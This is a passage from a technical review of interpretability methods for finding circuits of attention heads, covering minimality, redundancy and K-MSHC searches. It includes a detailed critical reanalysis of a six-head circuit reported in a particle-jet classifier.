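A circuit is irreducible if it passes the leave-one-out test at every head. It is smallest if no other circuit that does the task has fewer heads. In the example with two sub-circuits, the three-head one is irreducible but not smallest, and the difference in size could be much larger. If one sub-circuit had two heads and the other had ten, a search that discarded a head from the smaller one would be left with the larger one, and could not shrink it by removing any single head.

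A model can have more than one irreducible circuit for a task, and more than one smallest circuit. If the task needs A and either X or Y, then {A, X} and {A, Y} are both irreducible and both as small as possible. The order in which a search tests components decides which circuit it returns, as with ACDC.

If adding a head never hurts, leave-one-out tests can show whether a model has only one irreducible circuit. Each test removes one head from the full model. If the model fails without that head, so does every smaller set that lacks it, so the head belongs to every sufficient circuit. A final test keeps only the heads identified in this way. If they do the task, they are the only irreducible circuit and also the smallest sufficient one. If they don't, there are at least two irreducible circuits. A model with sixteen heads needs only seventeen tests.

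GPT-2 small is an example of the second outcome. On the "Mary and John" task, backup heads can replace its three main name-copying heads, so for each of the three, some circuit without it performs almost as well as the full model.

Suppressors and noise break the assumption that adding a head never hurts. Suppose one head in a circuit writes an irrelevant signal that would distort the class score, and another cancels it. Removing either head alone hurts performance, so both count as necessary under the leave-one-out test, even though removing them together does no harm. The circuit is irreducible because no single head can be removed, but it still contains two heads that the task doesn't need.

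Leave-one-out takes $n$ tests for a circuit of $n$ heads. If adding heads never makes the circuit worse, one pass that permanently discards each head whose removal makes no difference produces an irreducible circuit, because a head that is needed now stays needed after others are removed. Finding a smallest circuit may require testing all $2^n$ subsets.

Even a clever search may have to test thousands of sets of heads. Suppose a model with sixteen heads works whenever at least seven are on and fails with six or fewer, except that one particular set of six may also work. A researcher who can only switch heads on and off has to test that exact set to find out, because every other set gives the same result whether or not the exception exists. There are 8,008 sets of six, and in the worst case the researcher has to test them all. Looking at attention patterns or weights as well may narrow the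 search, but no general method can guarantee finding a smallest circuit from a few ablations alone. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, call the exact search for their kind of minimal circuit "likely computationally intractable" and cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the complexity of circuit discovery.

Testing every subset of heads is more practical in small models. Sixteen heads have 65,536 subsets, which would take about 18 hours to test at one second each. A proposed circuit of six heads has only 64, so testing them all is easy. The results would show which heads can replace each other, which depend on each other, and whether a smaller subset performs just as well.

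### Sets in which any K heads will do

The K in K-MSHC is a number of heads, and the name stands for the $(K, \epsilon)$-Minimum Sufficient Head Circuit. This kind of circuit allows for heads that can replace each other. Chowdhary and colleagues look for a set $H$ such that removing all of it damages performance, while putting back any $K$ of its heads repairs a stated share of the damage. With $S$ as the performance and $B$ as a damaged baseline model, the repaired model has to reach the threshold

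$$U = S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big)$$

An $\epsilon$ of 1 demands full recovery, and 0 demands none. The condition on $H$ is

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \ge U \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K$$

and the circuit is the smallest such $H$. The requirement that the model do badly without $H$ appears in the paper as a property of the definition, but it has to be an extra condition. Otherwise any $K$ heads would qualify, since putting all of them back simply restores the full model.

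For the two late heads in the truth table, let $K$ = 1 and $\epsilon$ = 1. If either head is enough, $H$ = {X, Y} meets the condition, because the model fails when both are removed and works again when either is restored. Leave-one-out had missed both heads. If the model needs both, {X, Y} doesn't qualify, because restoring only one doesn't fix the model. (Among all three heads, the smallest $H$ would be {A} alone, so the definition also favours bottlenecks.) Whenever $H$ has more than $K$ heads, removing any single one should leave performance above the threshold, at least if extra heads don't hurt, so these circuits are nearly the opposite of irreducible ones.

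The search for $H$ has two stages:

1. Remove all the heads in five neighbouring layers, measure the drop in performance, and slide this window through the network. The heads in the quarter of layers with the largest drops become the candidates.
2. Switch off all the candidates. Put back a random half of them, do this for ten different random halves, and note which half performs worst.
3. If that half falls below the threshold, discard its heads from the candidates. If even the worst half is good enough, try smaller subsets, halving their size each time but not going below $K$.
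4. Stop when subsets of $K$ heads reach the threshold.

Discarding a whole subset is risky when heads depend on each other. If the model needs both heads X and Y, a random subset with X but not Y will perform badly, and the search may discard X only because Y was missing.

The search also samples ten subsets rather than testing them all. Chowdhary and colleagues bound the chance that the samples include no failing subset. They assume that a share $\delta$ of the candidate heads contributes little and that a subset fails if such heads make up more than a share $\delta_T$ of it. With $N$ samples of $K$ heads each, the chance that none fails is at most $\exp(-2NK(\delta - \delta_T)^2)$. For ten samples of ten heads, this bound is negligible if the two shares differ by 0.3, but it is 14% if they differ by 0.1.

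They applied the method to the language model Gemma-9B with $K$ = 10 and $\epsilon$ = 0.25, and repeated the search twenty times for each of three yes-or-no tasks. The tasks were judging grammar ("that actress" against "that actresses"), checking sums, and checking short arithmetic stories. To measure performance, they compressed the model's final vector to at most five numbers and trained a new linear classifier to separate right from wrong examples. A high score therefore means that the information is available at the end of the network, whether or not the model would use it to produce its own answer.

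The table gives their median scores, with the threshold that follows from them in the last column. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Full model | Without the critical layers | Threshold for "sufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic stories | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Removing a quarter of the layers reduced performance on all three tasks to near guessing, which shows that the first stage found layers that matter. But "sufficient" in this study means only a modest improvement on a badly damaged model. For sums, ten heads count as sufficient with a score of 0.66, compared with 0.99 for the full model.

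For grammar, the search selected heads mostly in the first seven layers. For stories, it selected heads near the start and in the middle of the network, and for sums, heads throughout. Chowdhary and colleagues report that sums and stories share more of their important heads than sums and grammar do, but the overlaps are about 10% and 9%, too close to conclude much from. Heads that appeared in at least 95% of the searches for one task rarely did so for another.

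The selected heads varied from one search to the next. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several circuits that work equally well. This is plausible, but a random search on batches of 50 examples of each kind would give varying results even if there were only one circuit. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to test each of the different circuits on the same new data.

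### Circuits without a necessary head

Several studies of real models have found groups of heads that matter a great deal together and very little one at a time. The clearest numbers come from Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion to the paper on pattern-selective heads. Xu trained a language model with eight layers of sixteen heads on children's stories, some of which contained a retrieval task. The text states a secret code, continues with something else, and then asks for the code. Four heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs became much more varied while the model was learning the task. Xu then set heads to zero in the whole model:

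| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four others, as a control | 0.847 |
| A random set | 0.831 |
| All sixteen | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by amounts that add up to 0.37, but removing them together lowers it by 0.69. Evidently the heads can partly compensate for one another, or accuracy doesn't reflect everything each one contributes. The control is convincing, since removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference and removing all sixteen did hardly more damage than removing the chosen four.

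It is less clear whether head 3 belongs in the circuit. Removing it lowered accuracy no more than removing a random set did, so a leave-one-out test would drop it. But it may matter once other heads are removed. Xu removed the heads singly and all together, but not three at a time. Comparing accuracy without heads 6, 14 and 15 to accuracy without all four heads would directly test whether head 3 belongs. This would be one case of the minimality test of Wang and colleagues.

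Xu trained the same architecture from other random starting points, and the method picked out different heads each time. In one of these retrained models, it chose four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four first-layer heads that mattered in the original model cut it to 0.251. This result contradicts a figure caption in the paper, which says that removing heads chosen in another model has no effect. Removing random heads from the last two layers left accuracy at 0.518. In the original model, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left accuracy at 0.826. Both models do the task, but only the retrained model relies on late heads as well as early ones. These removals cannot show whether its early heads feed its late ones.

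*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) deals with interchangeable heads more directly. The paper's small transformer has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. The prompt assigns colours to symbols and gives an example of a rule for arranging them. The model then applies the rule to a new pair of symbols, with 98% accuracy. One decoder head attends to the colour the model should write next.

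To find out where this head's keys come from, Tang and colleagues used a keep-only-one test. They replaced the output of every encoder head but one with its average, held the decoder head's queries at their ordinary values, and measured how well the decoder head still found the right colour. This test can detect a head even if another head could do the same job. It does not work for a head whose signal has to pass through a second one, because the second head's output is also averaged. They therefore also kept chains of two heads intact, and found an early encoder head that marks each symbol's position in the question and a later one that passes this position on to the matching colour.

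The researchers then ablated each head together with a near-duplicate, another head that worked similarly. Ablating the early pair erased the position information from the later head's output, and ablating the later pair erased it from the decoder head's keys. These results show that the position information travels along this route. The tests measured that information rather than the final answer, so they don't show how much accuracy depends on it.

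Another problem arises when researchers test single heads and groups of heads in different ways. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a language model answers correctly until the prompt includes a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". The study searched 40 to 50 heads in each of five models for one whose removal would stop the model from following the hint. In four models, averaging out the best head reduced how often the model followed the hint by at most one percentage point more than averaging out a random head. But in three models, intervening on the best eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the changed answers, while intervening on random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

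This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears, because the two interventions are not equivalent. For single heads, Gupta and colleagues inserted an average output. For groups, they inserted the outputs from the same question without the hint, which can actively favour the right answer. In the fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, averaging out the best head lowered the rate of giving in to the hint from 58% to 48%, but it also reduced accuracy on questions without a hint from 100% to 83%. Inserting the same head's output from the question without the hint reversed 53% of the changed answers in the instruction-tuned version. The single-head test also included some questions from which the software had accidentally dropped the hint, which dilutes its figures. The eight heads clearly account for much of the hint's effect, but how far they can replace each other remains unknown.

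A circuit may have no necessary head because its heads are redundant, or because each contributes only a small part of the effect. In Gao and Gao's sentence-labelling task, about ninety heads in Qwen3-4B compare the new sentence with the earlier examples and copy the matching labels. Removing twenty of these "reader" heads lowered the margin for the right label by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09.

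Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited size of each head's output. No head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, however well each one can tell the classes apart. If the readers were otherwise interchangeable, strengthening a few of them should compensate for losing the rest. To test this, they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the outputs of the other three by four. With rare words as labels, the multiplication reduced the loss from 0.89 to 0.46. With symbols, the loss fell only from 0.50 to 0.44, and a larger multiplier made the result worse. The readers therefore do not all carry the same information, even though removing any one of them has little effect.

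Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough. They kept 79 of the model's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from other prompts, though only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. They report that the circuit retained about 60% of the margin, but their figures work out to 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. Random sets of about the same size retained 14% or less, so the chosen heads did far better than chance, but a good part of the computation lies outside them. They did not run the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, in which a head may prove necessary after other heads are removed.

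Adding another 110 heads raised the circuit's margin to 1.26 above the full model's for rare words and 0.89 above it for symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is now complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But the smaller circuit's margin was only 0.47 and 0.28 below the full model's, so the larger circuit is a worse match by the faithfulness formula. The heads still missing mostly suppress the answer, so leaving them out makes the circuit better at the task than the full model.

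## A worked case: a six-head circuit in a particle-jet classifier

In a May 2026 study, Rai and Ganguly report a circuit in which one early head supplies a signal, three heads in the next layer relay it, and a head in the last layer reads it out. They published enough numbers for a reader to check much of this, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### The jets and the model

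A top quark decays almost at once into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson often decays into two more quarks. If the top quark moves fast enough, the debris from all three quarks forms a single jet with three dense cores, called prongs. Rai and Ganguly used a public benchmark of simulated jets in a narrow momentum range, half of them from top quarks. They trained the model on 200,000 jets and tested it on 50,000.

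The model has about 1.3 million parameters. It reaches an AUC of 0.9793, a little below the roughly 0.985 of a full-size Particle Transformer on the same benchmark. Rai and Ganguly trained five copies with different random seeds, but used only the first for most experiments.

Layer and head numbers start at zero, so L0H1 is the second head of the first layer and L3H3 is the last head of the last layer.

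### The ablation ranking

In this model, a learned number called a gain multiplies each head's output before it enters the residual stream. Rai and Ganguly ablated a head by setting its gain to zero and measured how far the average logit difference fell over 5,000 top jets. Averaged over the five copies, removing L0H1 reduced the difference by 1.49 and removing L1H3 reduced it by 1.47. The intact model's average difference on top jets is about 3.7, so each of these heads accounts for about 40% of it by this measure.

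Twelve of the sixteen heads had an effect of more than two standard deviations. The proposed circuit consists of the top six (L0H1, L1H3, L0H2, L1H0, L1H1 and L3H3). Stopping at six seems to have been a choice, since six more heads also had detectable effects. The ranking also relies on zero ablation and on a score averaged only over top jets, both of which have known weaknesses.

The method also depends on where the gain acts. Setting the gain to zero removes a head if the gain multiplies each head's output separately, but removes part of the mixture if the gain acts after the output matrix has mixed the four heads. Rai and Ganguly describe the first arrangement, and their code would confirm it.

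The same six heads ranked highest in all five copies, though their order varied. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data rather than one copy's random starting point. But the agreement is surprisingly close, because the four heads of a layer differ only in their random weights before training. Even if every copy learned the same circuit, its heads should have different numbers in different copies.

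Head 0 uses the same pair term in every layer, and so do heads 1, 2 and 3, so the numbering in one layer is not independent of the numbering in the next. But renumbering the heads the same way in every layer, along with their pair terms, gives an equally likely starting point. Each of the 24 possible renumberings turns these six heads into a different set. A second copy would therefore have the same six head numbers at most one time in 24, and four copies besides the first would all have them at most one time in about 330,000.

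This calculation is inferred from the architecture and does not appear in the paper, and there may be an innocent explanation. The five copies may have started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the training data, or Rai and Ganguly may have matched up the heads before averaging. The ablations may also have all run on one trained copy with five samples of jets. The reported standard deviations would fit that, because they are between 0.050 and 0.056 for every head, even though the effects range from −0.11 to 1.49. Five separately trained networks would probably vary more at some heads than at others. Random samples of 5,000 jets would give about this spread at every head if the logit differences of single jets had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4. There is also a smaller mismatch in the AUCs, since the first copy has 0.9796 in the list of five, but the analysed model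 has 0.9793, the figure listed for the fifth.

### What the patching scores mean

Rai and Ganguly next patched the six heads one at a time, restoring each head's clean output in a run on jets with replaced particles. They call the recovery score a "direct effect", although it measures a total effect.

Over 2,000 test jets, the average logit difference was 0.021 on clean inputs and 0.089 on corrupted ones. The gap between them is −0.068. Multiplying a score by this gap and adding 0.089 gives the logit difference that the patched model actually produced. For L0H1, this is

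$$0.089 + 4.25 \times (-0.068) \approx -0.20$$

The table gives the same conversion for the other heads. The fourth column comes from a second kind of corruption, in which Rai and Ganguly swapped whole jets within the batch.

| Head | Claimed role | Score | Score, whole jets swapped | Patched logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | primary source | +4.25 | +3.78 | −0.20 |
| L0H2 | secondary source | −1.92 | −1.72 | 0.22 |
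| L1H0 | relay | −1.13 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
| L1H1 | relay | −2.95 | −2.51 | 0.29 |
| L1H3 | relay | −2.48 | −2.17 | 0.26 |
| L3H3 | readout | +0.71 | +0.66 | 0.04 |

Restoring L0H1 moves the model further from its clean result, although Rai and Ganguly interpret the head's +4.25 as "super-recovery" and conclude that L0H1 alone can restore most of the signal. The patched value of −0.20 is 0.22 away from the clean value of 0.021, while the corrupted value was only 0.07 away. L3H3 is the only one of the six heads whose patch brings the result closer to the clean value.

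The signs of the scores don't support the roles either. Rai and Ganguly argue that the heads with negative scores depend on L0H1's signal, so inserting their clean outputs into a corrupted run creates an inconsistency. But inserting these four heads' outputs raised the model's preference for "top" by 0.08 to 0.20, while inserting L0H1's lowered it by 0.29. The four scores are negative only because the gap between the clean and corrupted averages is negative. Had the clean average been slightly above the corrupted one, the same changes would have given L0H1 a negative score and the relays positive ones.

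The clean average of 0.021 is puzzling. Elsewhere in the study, top jets average about +3.7 and QCD jets about −2.5, so a sample of top jets should average about 3.7 and a balanced sample about 0.6. If the patching sample did mix the two classes, its average is a poor measure of a head's effect, because a head that raises top jets by 1 and lowers QCD jets by 1 would leave the average of a balanced sample unchanged.

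All six signs were the same under the second corruption, which Rai and Ganguly present as a check on the first. The scores were 7 to 41% smaller, which they attribute to a smaller gap. But dividing by a smaller gap makes a score larger, so the raw changes must have shrunk even more than the scores did. It is also unclear where the gap came from, since swapping whole jets within a batch does not change the batch average. There should be no gap unless the average covered only some of the jets.

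Their third corruption, Gaussian noise, gave a positive gap. At every strength they tried, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, the model classified the jets as QCD with high confidence. They suspect that the training data covers such a narrow momentum range that any noisy jet falls outside it, and they recommend using only realistic corruptions. This is sensible, but a realistic corruption can still leave a gap too small to divide by.

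### The links between the heads

To find out how the six heads are connected, Rai and Ganguly restored a sender's clean output in a corrupted run and measured how far the receiver's output moved:

$$\Delta(S \to T) = \big\lVert\, o_T^{\,\text{sender restored}} - o_T^{\,\text{corrupted}} \,\big\rVert_2$$

Here $o_T$ is the output of the receiving head, and the double bars stand for ordinary distance. They call $\Delta$ a path effect and report eleven of them, averaged over 2,000 jets:

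| Sender | to L1H0 | to L1H1 | to L1H3 | to L3H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 1.189 | 1.454 | 1.404 | 1.351 |
| L0H2 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| L1H0 | | | | 0.752 |
| L1H1 | | | | 0.683 |
| L1H3 | | | | 0.754 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.04 either side, so L0H1 clearly affects the later heads more than L0H2 does. The links into the second layer are also reasonably direct, because no other head lies between L0H1 and the three relays, only the first layer's feed-forward block and some normalisation.

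The figure of 1.351 for L0H1 and L3H3 is different, because two layers lie between these heads and Rai and Ganguly let all the components in those layers recompute. The effect could pass through the relays, a head outside the circuit or the feed-forward blocks, or straight along the residual stream, so the figure does not establish a direct path.

Even where the route is clear, the distance a receiver's output moves does not show whether it moved closer to its clean value, or whether the class score depends on the part that moved. The figures also depend much more on the sender than on the receiver, which is what we would expect if they mostly measured how much the sender's own output had changed. Almost any change in the first layer will disturb every head in later layers, so the natural control is to measure the effect on heads outside the circuit. Rai and Ganguly do not report this control.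 They also did not patch the other ten heads, and their chart sets the recovery scores for these heads to zero by convention.

### Removing heads two at a time

An experiment that Rai and Ganguly used for another purpose provides better evidence of a link. They ablated every pair of the six heads and listed the joint loss next to the sum of the two single losses. These sums are enough to recover the single losses. For example, the sum is 2.236 for L1H0 and L1H3, 2.136 for L1H1 and L1H3, and 1.375 for L1H0 and L1H1. Adding the three sums counts each head twice, so half the total, about 2.873, is the sum of the three single losses. Subtracting 1.375 leaves 1.498 for L1H3. Solving for all six heads gives values that fit the fifteen sums to within 0.001.

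Four of the pairs have both heads in the same layer:

| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.512 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| L1H0 and L1H3 | 0.738 | 1.498 | 0.738 |
| L1H1 and L1H3 | 0.638 | 1.498 | 0.638 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

In all four same-layer pairs, the joint loss equals the loss from removing just one of the two heads. None of the eleven pairs from different layers shows such a match. If the first row is right, removing L0H1 causes a loss of 1.51, and removing L0H2 as well reduces that loss by 0.78. This could happen once, if the second head were harmful without the first, but an exact match in all four rows is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It looks as if only one head was off in each of the four experiments, perhaps because the program reset a layer's gains to normal before switching off the second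 head. This is also an inference from the published numbers, and someone with the code could check it in minutes.

Rai and Ganguly conclude from these four pairs that the heads in each layer are partly redundant, meaning that they can stand in for each other to some extent, because the joint losses are smaller than the sums. If only one head was off, the comparison does not show this. If both were off, their inference is reversed, because heads that can replace each other have a joint loss larger than the sum.

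They also point out that the outputs of L0H1 and L0H2, averaged over jets, are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and that the three relays have similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. But two heads that write the same large constant will look parallel whatever else they write. The similarity between heads in different layers never exceeded 0.48, so the measure may just separate one layer from another. An obvious check would be to compare these heads with the ones left out of the circuit.

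The pairs from different layers are more informative. Subtracting a first-layer head's own loss from a joint loss shows how much a later head still matters once the first-layer head is gone:

| Later head | Loss in the intact model | Loss with L0H1 already off | Loss with L0H2 already off |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H0 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| L1H1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L1H3 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
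| L3H3 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

All four later heads matter less without L0H1, and L3H3 loses about 60% of its effect. This is what should happen if these heads use a signal from L0H1. L3H3 seems to depend on L0H1 in particular, and not just to matter less because the model is damaged. In the table of pairs, removing L1H3 does almost as much damage as removing L0H1 (1.50 against 1.51), but L3H3 still has an effect of 0.52 without L1H3.

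By the same measure, there is little sign that the relays feed the readout head. L3H3 keeps its full effect when L1H1 is off and nearly all of it when L1H3 is off. Only removing L1H0 makes a noticeable difference, reducing the effect to 0.41. The evidence for the early-to-late link therefore looks stronger than the evidence for the chain that is supposed to carry it. This evidence is still limited to zero ablation on top jets, and an interaction between two ablations does not reveal the route. L0H1's signal may reach L3H3 through the feed-forward blocks or through a head that Rai and Ganguly left out. The two heads might also interact only later, in the class-attention blocks.

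### Adding heads one at a time

For the sufficiency test, Rai and Ganguly switched off all but one of the sixteen heads, then restored the circuit's other heads in order of their recovery scores. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts only the AUC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

| Heads on | AUC | 95% interval | Share of full AUC | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
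| L0H1 | 0.8676 | 0.8641–0.8710 | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| + L3H3 | 0.8921 | 0.8888–0.8953 | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| + L1H0 | 0.9054 | 0.9026–0.9079 | 92.5% | 84.6% |
| + L0H2 | 0.9089 | 0.9062–0.9114 | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| + L1H3 | 0.9469 | 0.9450–0.9488 | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| + L1H1 | 0.9527 | 0.9510–0.9544 | 97.3% | 94.5% |

The six heads recover 97.3% of the full model's AUC, or 94.5% of its AUC above chance. The circuit wrongly ranks a QCD jet above a top jet in 4.7% of pairs, more than twice the full model's rate of 2.1%.

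This test depends on switching off several heads in a layer at once, so it needs checking if the pair experiment went wrong. Suppose the program had kept only the highest-numbered head in each layer switched off. Turning L1H0 back on would then have changed nothing, because L1H3 would have been the only head off in that layer both before and after. But the AUC rose by 0.013, which rules out a simple fault of this kind for this table, though not every fault.

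A more basic gap is that the table has no row for the model with all heads off, when its feed-forward and class-attention blocks would still be running. Without that baseline, the claim that L0H1 alone achieves 88.6% of the full AUC means little. L0H1 would have added almost nothing if the baseline AUC were 0.85, but it would account for all of the above-chance performance if the baseline were 0.5.

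L1H3 produces the largest jump in AUC, from 0.909 to 0.947, although it is added fifth. Rai and Ganguly conclude that it only works once the earlier heads are in place, which they call the defining signature of a relay. But they never tried adding it earlier. Ablating L1H3 caused the second-largest loss, so it might have produced a large jump whenever it was added. Measuring the AUC with only L0H1 and L1H3 would show which explanation is right.

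The second row also fits poorly with the relay account. L3H3 raises the AUC by 0.025 while all three relays are off, so it can contribute without them. There is no result for L3H3 alone, so it is unknown whether it needs L0H1 to contribute.

Rai and Ganguly say they did not run a true test of minimality, which they think would take a method such as ACDC. Leave-one-out tests are a simpler start, and the paper's table already contains one. The fifth row is the circuit without L1H1, so removing that head lowers the AUC by 0.0058. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but it is only about 1% of the AUC above chance. The other rows don't give leave-one-out losses because each lacks more than one head of the finished circuit.

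### How special are these six heads?

Rai and Ganguly compared the chosen circuit with 200 random sets of six heads, computing the AUC of each set with the other ten heads off. The sets averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Some scored above 0.93 and others below 0.65. Eight of the 200 did at least as well as the chosen circuit.

There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from sixteen, so if 4% of these sets do as well, the total is about 320. Because the 4% comes from a sample of 200, the true number could be anywhere from about 140 to 620. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that their circuit is not unique and that the model appears partly redundant. They argue that the circuit stands out because it also has a clear source–relay–readout structure, which random sets generally lack. However, they did not patch any of the eight equally good sets to check their structure.

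The comparison also favors the circuit, which has two heads in the first layer and three in the second. About one in nine random sets has no first-layer head, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with which heads the circuit contains. A fairer control would use sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit. There are only 96 of these, including the circuit itself, so Rai and Ganguly could test them all.

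The circuit's performance varies with the kind of jet. It keeps 99.4% of the full model's AUC on jets with few particles, 92.6% on jets with many particles, and between 90.6% and 92.4% within each third of the jet mass range. Counting only AUC above chance, it keeps 80 to 83% within the thirds, compared with 94.5% for all jets together. Top jets tend to be heavier than QCD jets, and grouping jets by mass removes most of this difference. The lower figures within the thirds therefore suggest that the circuit relies on mass more than the full model does and keeps less of the other information the model uses.

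### What is already there after one layer

Rai and Ganguly also tested how early in the model the answer can be read from the residual stream. They first used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through a model and feeds it directly to the final classifier, skipping the layers in between. They averaged the stream over all the particles in a jet before applying the classifier. They then trained a probe, a new linear classifier, on the averaged stream at each depth, using 7,000 jets for training and 3,000 for testing.

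| Depth | Logit lens AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attention layer | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| After the first | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After the second | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After the third | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After the fourth | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After the first class-attention block | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| After the second | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The probes reach an AUC of 0.971 after one layer, close to the best of any later layer, so nearly all the information that a linear classifier can use is available by then. With the logit lens alone, the model seems to make its whole decision in the first class-attention block. The lens applies the final classifier to averaged particle vectors, but that classifier was trained on the class token, so there was little reason to expect it to rank jets correctly from those vectors. Even the lens's AUC of 0.111 is informative, since reversing the ranking would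 give 0.889.

Rai and Ganguly describe the class-attention block as a "basis rotation" that turns a finished signal into the form the final classifier expects. The comparison supports the general idea that the block changes the form of the information more than its amount. But attention and feed-forward processing are not literally a rotation, and a probe can only show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion model, for example, one token held a quotient that the output positions never used.

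A linear classifier reading the stream after one layer scores 0.971, compared with 0.953 for the six-head circuit, which spans four layers. One that reads the particle embeddings, before any head has acted, scores 0.918, compared with 0.868 for L0H1 alone. The comparison isn't quite fair to the circuit, because the probes were trained separately and the rest of the masked model did not adapt to the missing heads. Still, if the class is so easy to read after one layer, the later heads may mostly be putting the evidence into a form that the class-attention blocks can use. They could be essential to this trained model without adding much information.

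### What the heads attend to

L0H1 attends mainly to pairs of particles that are close together and have a low combined mass, as when a particle sheds a soft fragment. L0H2, L1H0 and L1H3 attend more to heavy pairs, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.50 between their attention and the logarithm of the squared mass. In a top jet, many heavy pairs come from the W boson. Rai and Ganguly suggest that L0H1 summarises the soft radiation as a background against which the relays can pick out the W. This fits the correlations, but they did not test whether the relays use L0H1's output this way.

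The paper describes all three relays as attending to heavy pairs, but its own measurements contradict this for L1H1. It correlates each head's attention with how much a pair contributes to an energy correlator, a sum over pairs that weights the product of two particles' momenta by the angle between them. In top jets, the correlation was 0.37 for L1H0 and 0.51 for L1H3, but −0.10 for L1H1. L0H1 has almost the same value as L1H1, −0.09. Heads with the same number use the same pair term in every layer, which could explain the similarity. L1H3 and L3H3, which also share a term, have similar values too (0.51 and 0.55). An early head and a late one may therefore resemble each other because of this shared term, with no signal passing between them.

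Linear probes predicted two-prong measures from the residual stream better than three-prong ones, with the best measure of each type reaching an $R^2$ of 0.945 and 0.804, respectively. Rai and Ganguly infer that the model solves an easier problem, finding the W boson's two prongs instead of all three prongs in the jet. This is physically plausible, but the probes don't show which of these quantities the six heads use.

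### The runs that would settle it

*Jet Taggers Rediscover the Energy Correlators* (Patel, Ganguly and Rai, 2026), a talk given in Vienna on 16 September 2026, again describes a source–relay–readout circuit of six heads that recovers 97.3% of the AUC. It adds a study in which three explanation methods, applied to three kinds of jet classifier, assigned importance to the same measures of jet structure. That supports the talk's broader point about physics but doesn't test the links between the six heads.

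There appears to be no published reply or independent rerun. One would be feasible, because *particle transformer*, the public code for the full-size architecture, comes with a script that downloads a top-tagging dataset. The model is small, and most of the open questions need only a few runs:

1. Switch off all sixteen heads and measure the AUC. Then do the same with each head of the circuit on by itself.
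2. Repeat the four same-layer pair ablations, printing the gains during each run to confirm that both heads are off.
3. Test all 64 subsets of the six heads. This gives the five missing leave-one-out losses, shows whether L1H3 needs the other heads, and reveals any smaller set that does as well.
4. Test the 96 sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and if time allows all 8,008 sets of six.
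5. Publish the ablation ranking separately for each of the five copies, along with their starting weights.
6. Patch top jets with values from QCD jets of similar momentum. Going by the averages for the two classes, the gap would be about 6 instead of 0.07, and a recovery score would mean something.
7. With that corruption, restore L0H1's output only as L3H3 receives it, hold every other head and feed-forward block fixed, and measure the change in the class score. Then let the feed-forward blocks recompute, and after them the relays, to see which route carries the signal.

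## What circuits have shown in image, text, tabular and gene models

Most of the runs missing from the jet study are also missing from other studies. Since 2025, researchers have looked for circuits in classifiers of photographs, film reviews and voice recordings, and have run similar tests on models of tabular data and gene activity. Few of these studies isolated a link between two particular components. Two used their findings to correct a model's mistakes, which is a good test of the findings because the corrections could easily have failed.

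Finding a circuit takes more work than using probes, attention maps or input attribution, which scores each pixel or word by its effect on the answer. The extra work is worthwhile only if the circuit reveals something these methods don't.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a small example from image models that count objects. One image contains a square, and another adds a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vector into a run on the one-object image changes the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the one-object run into the two-object run changes the answer from 2 to 1, although the square is the same in both images. By that depth, the square's position apparently carries information about the whole image, and the model uses it, which a probe could not have shown by detecting the information alone.

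### Vi-CD and the connections in an image classifier

Żukowska and colleagues adapt ACDC, the edge-by-edge search developed for language models, to image models. They apply their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), to OpenCLIP and to ViT-B, which sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset.

The graph includes both attention heads and feed-forward blocks. All the heads in a layer share a single receiving node, which shortens the search, though each head still has its own outgoing edges. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 candidate edges instead of about 11,600. The disadvantage is that the circuit can show that a first-layer head feeds the attention in the tenth layer, but not which of the tenth layer's heads receives the signal.

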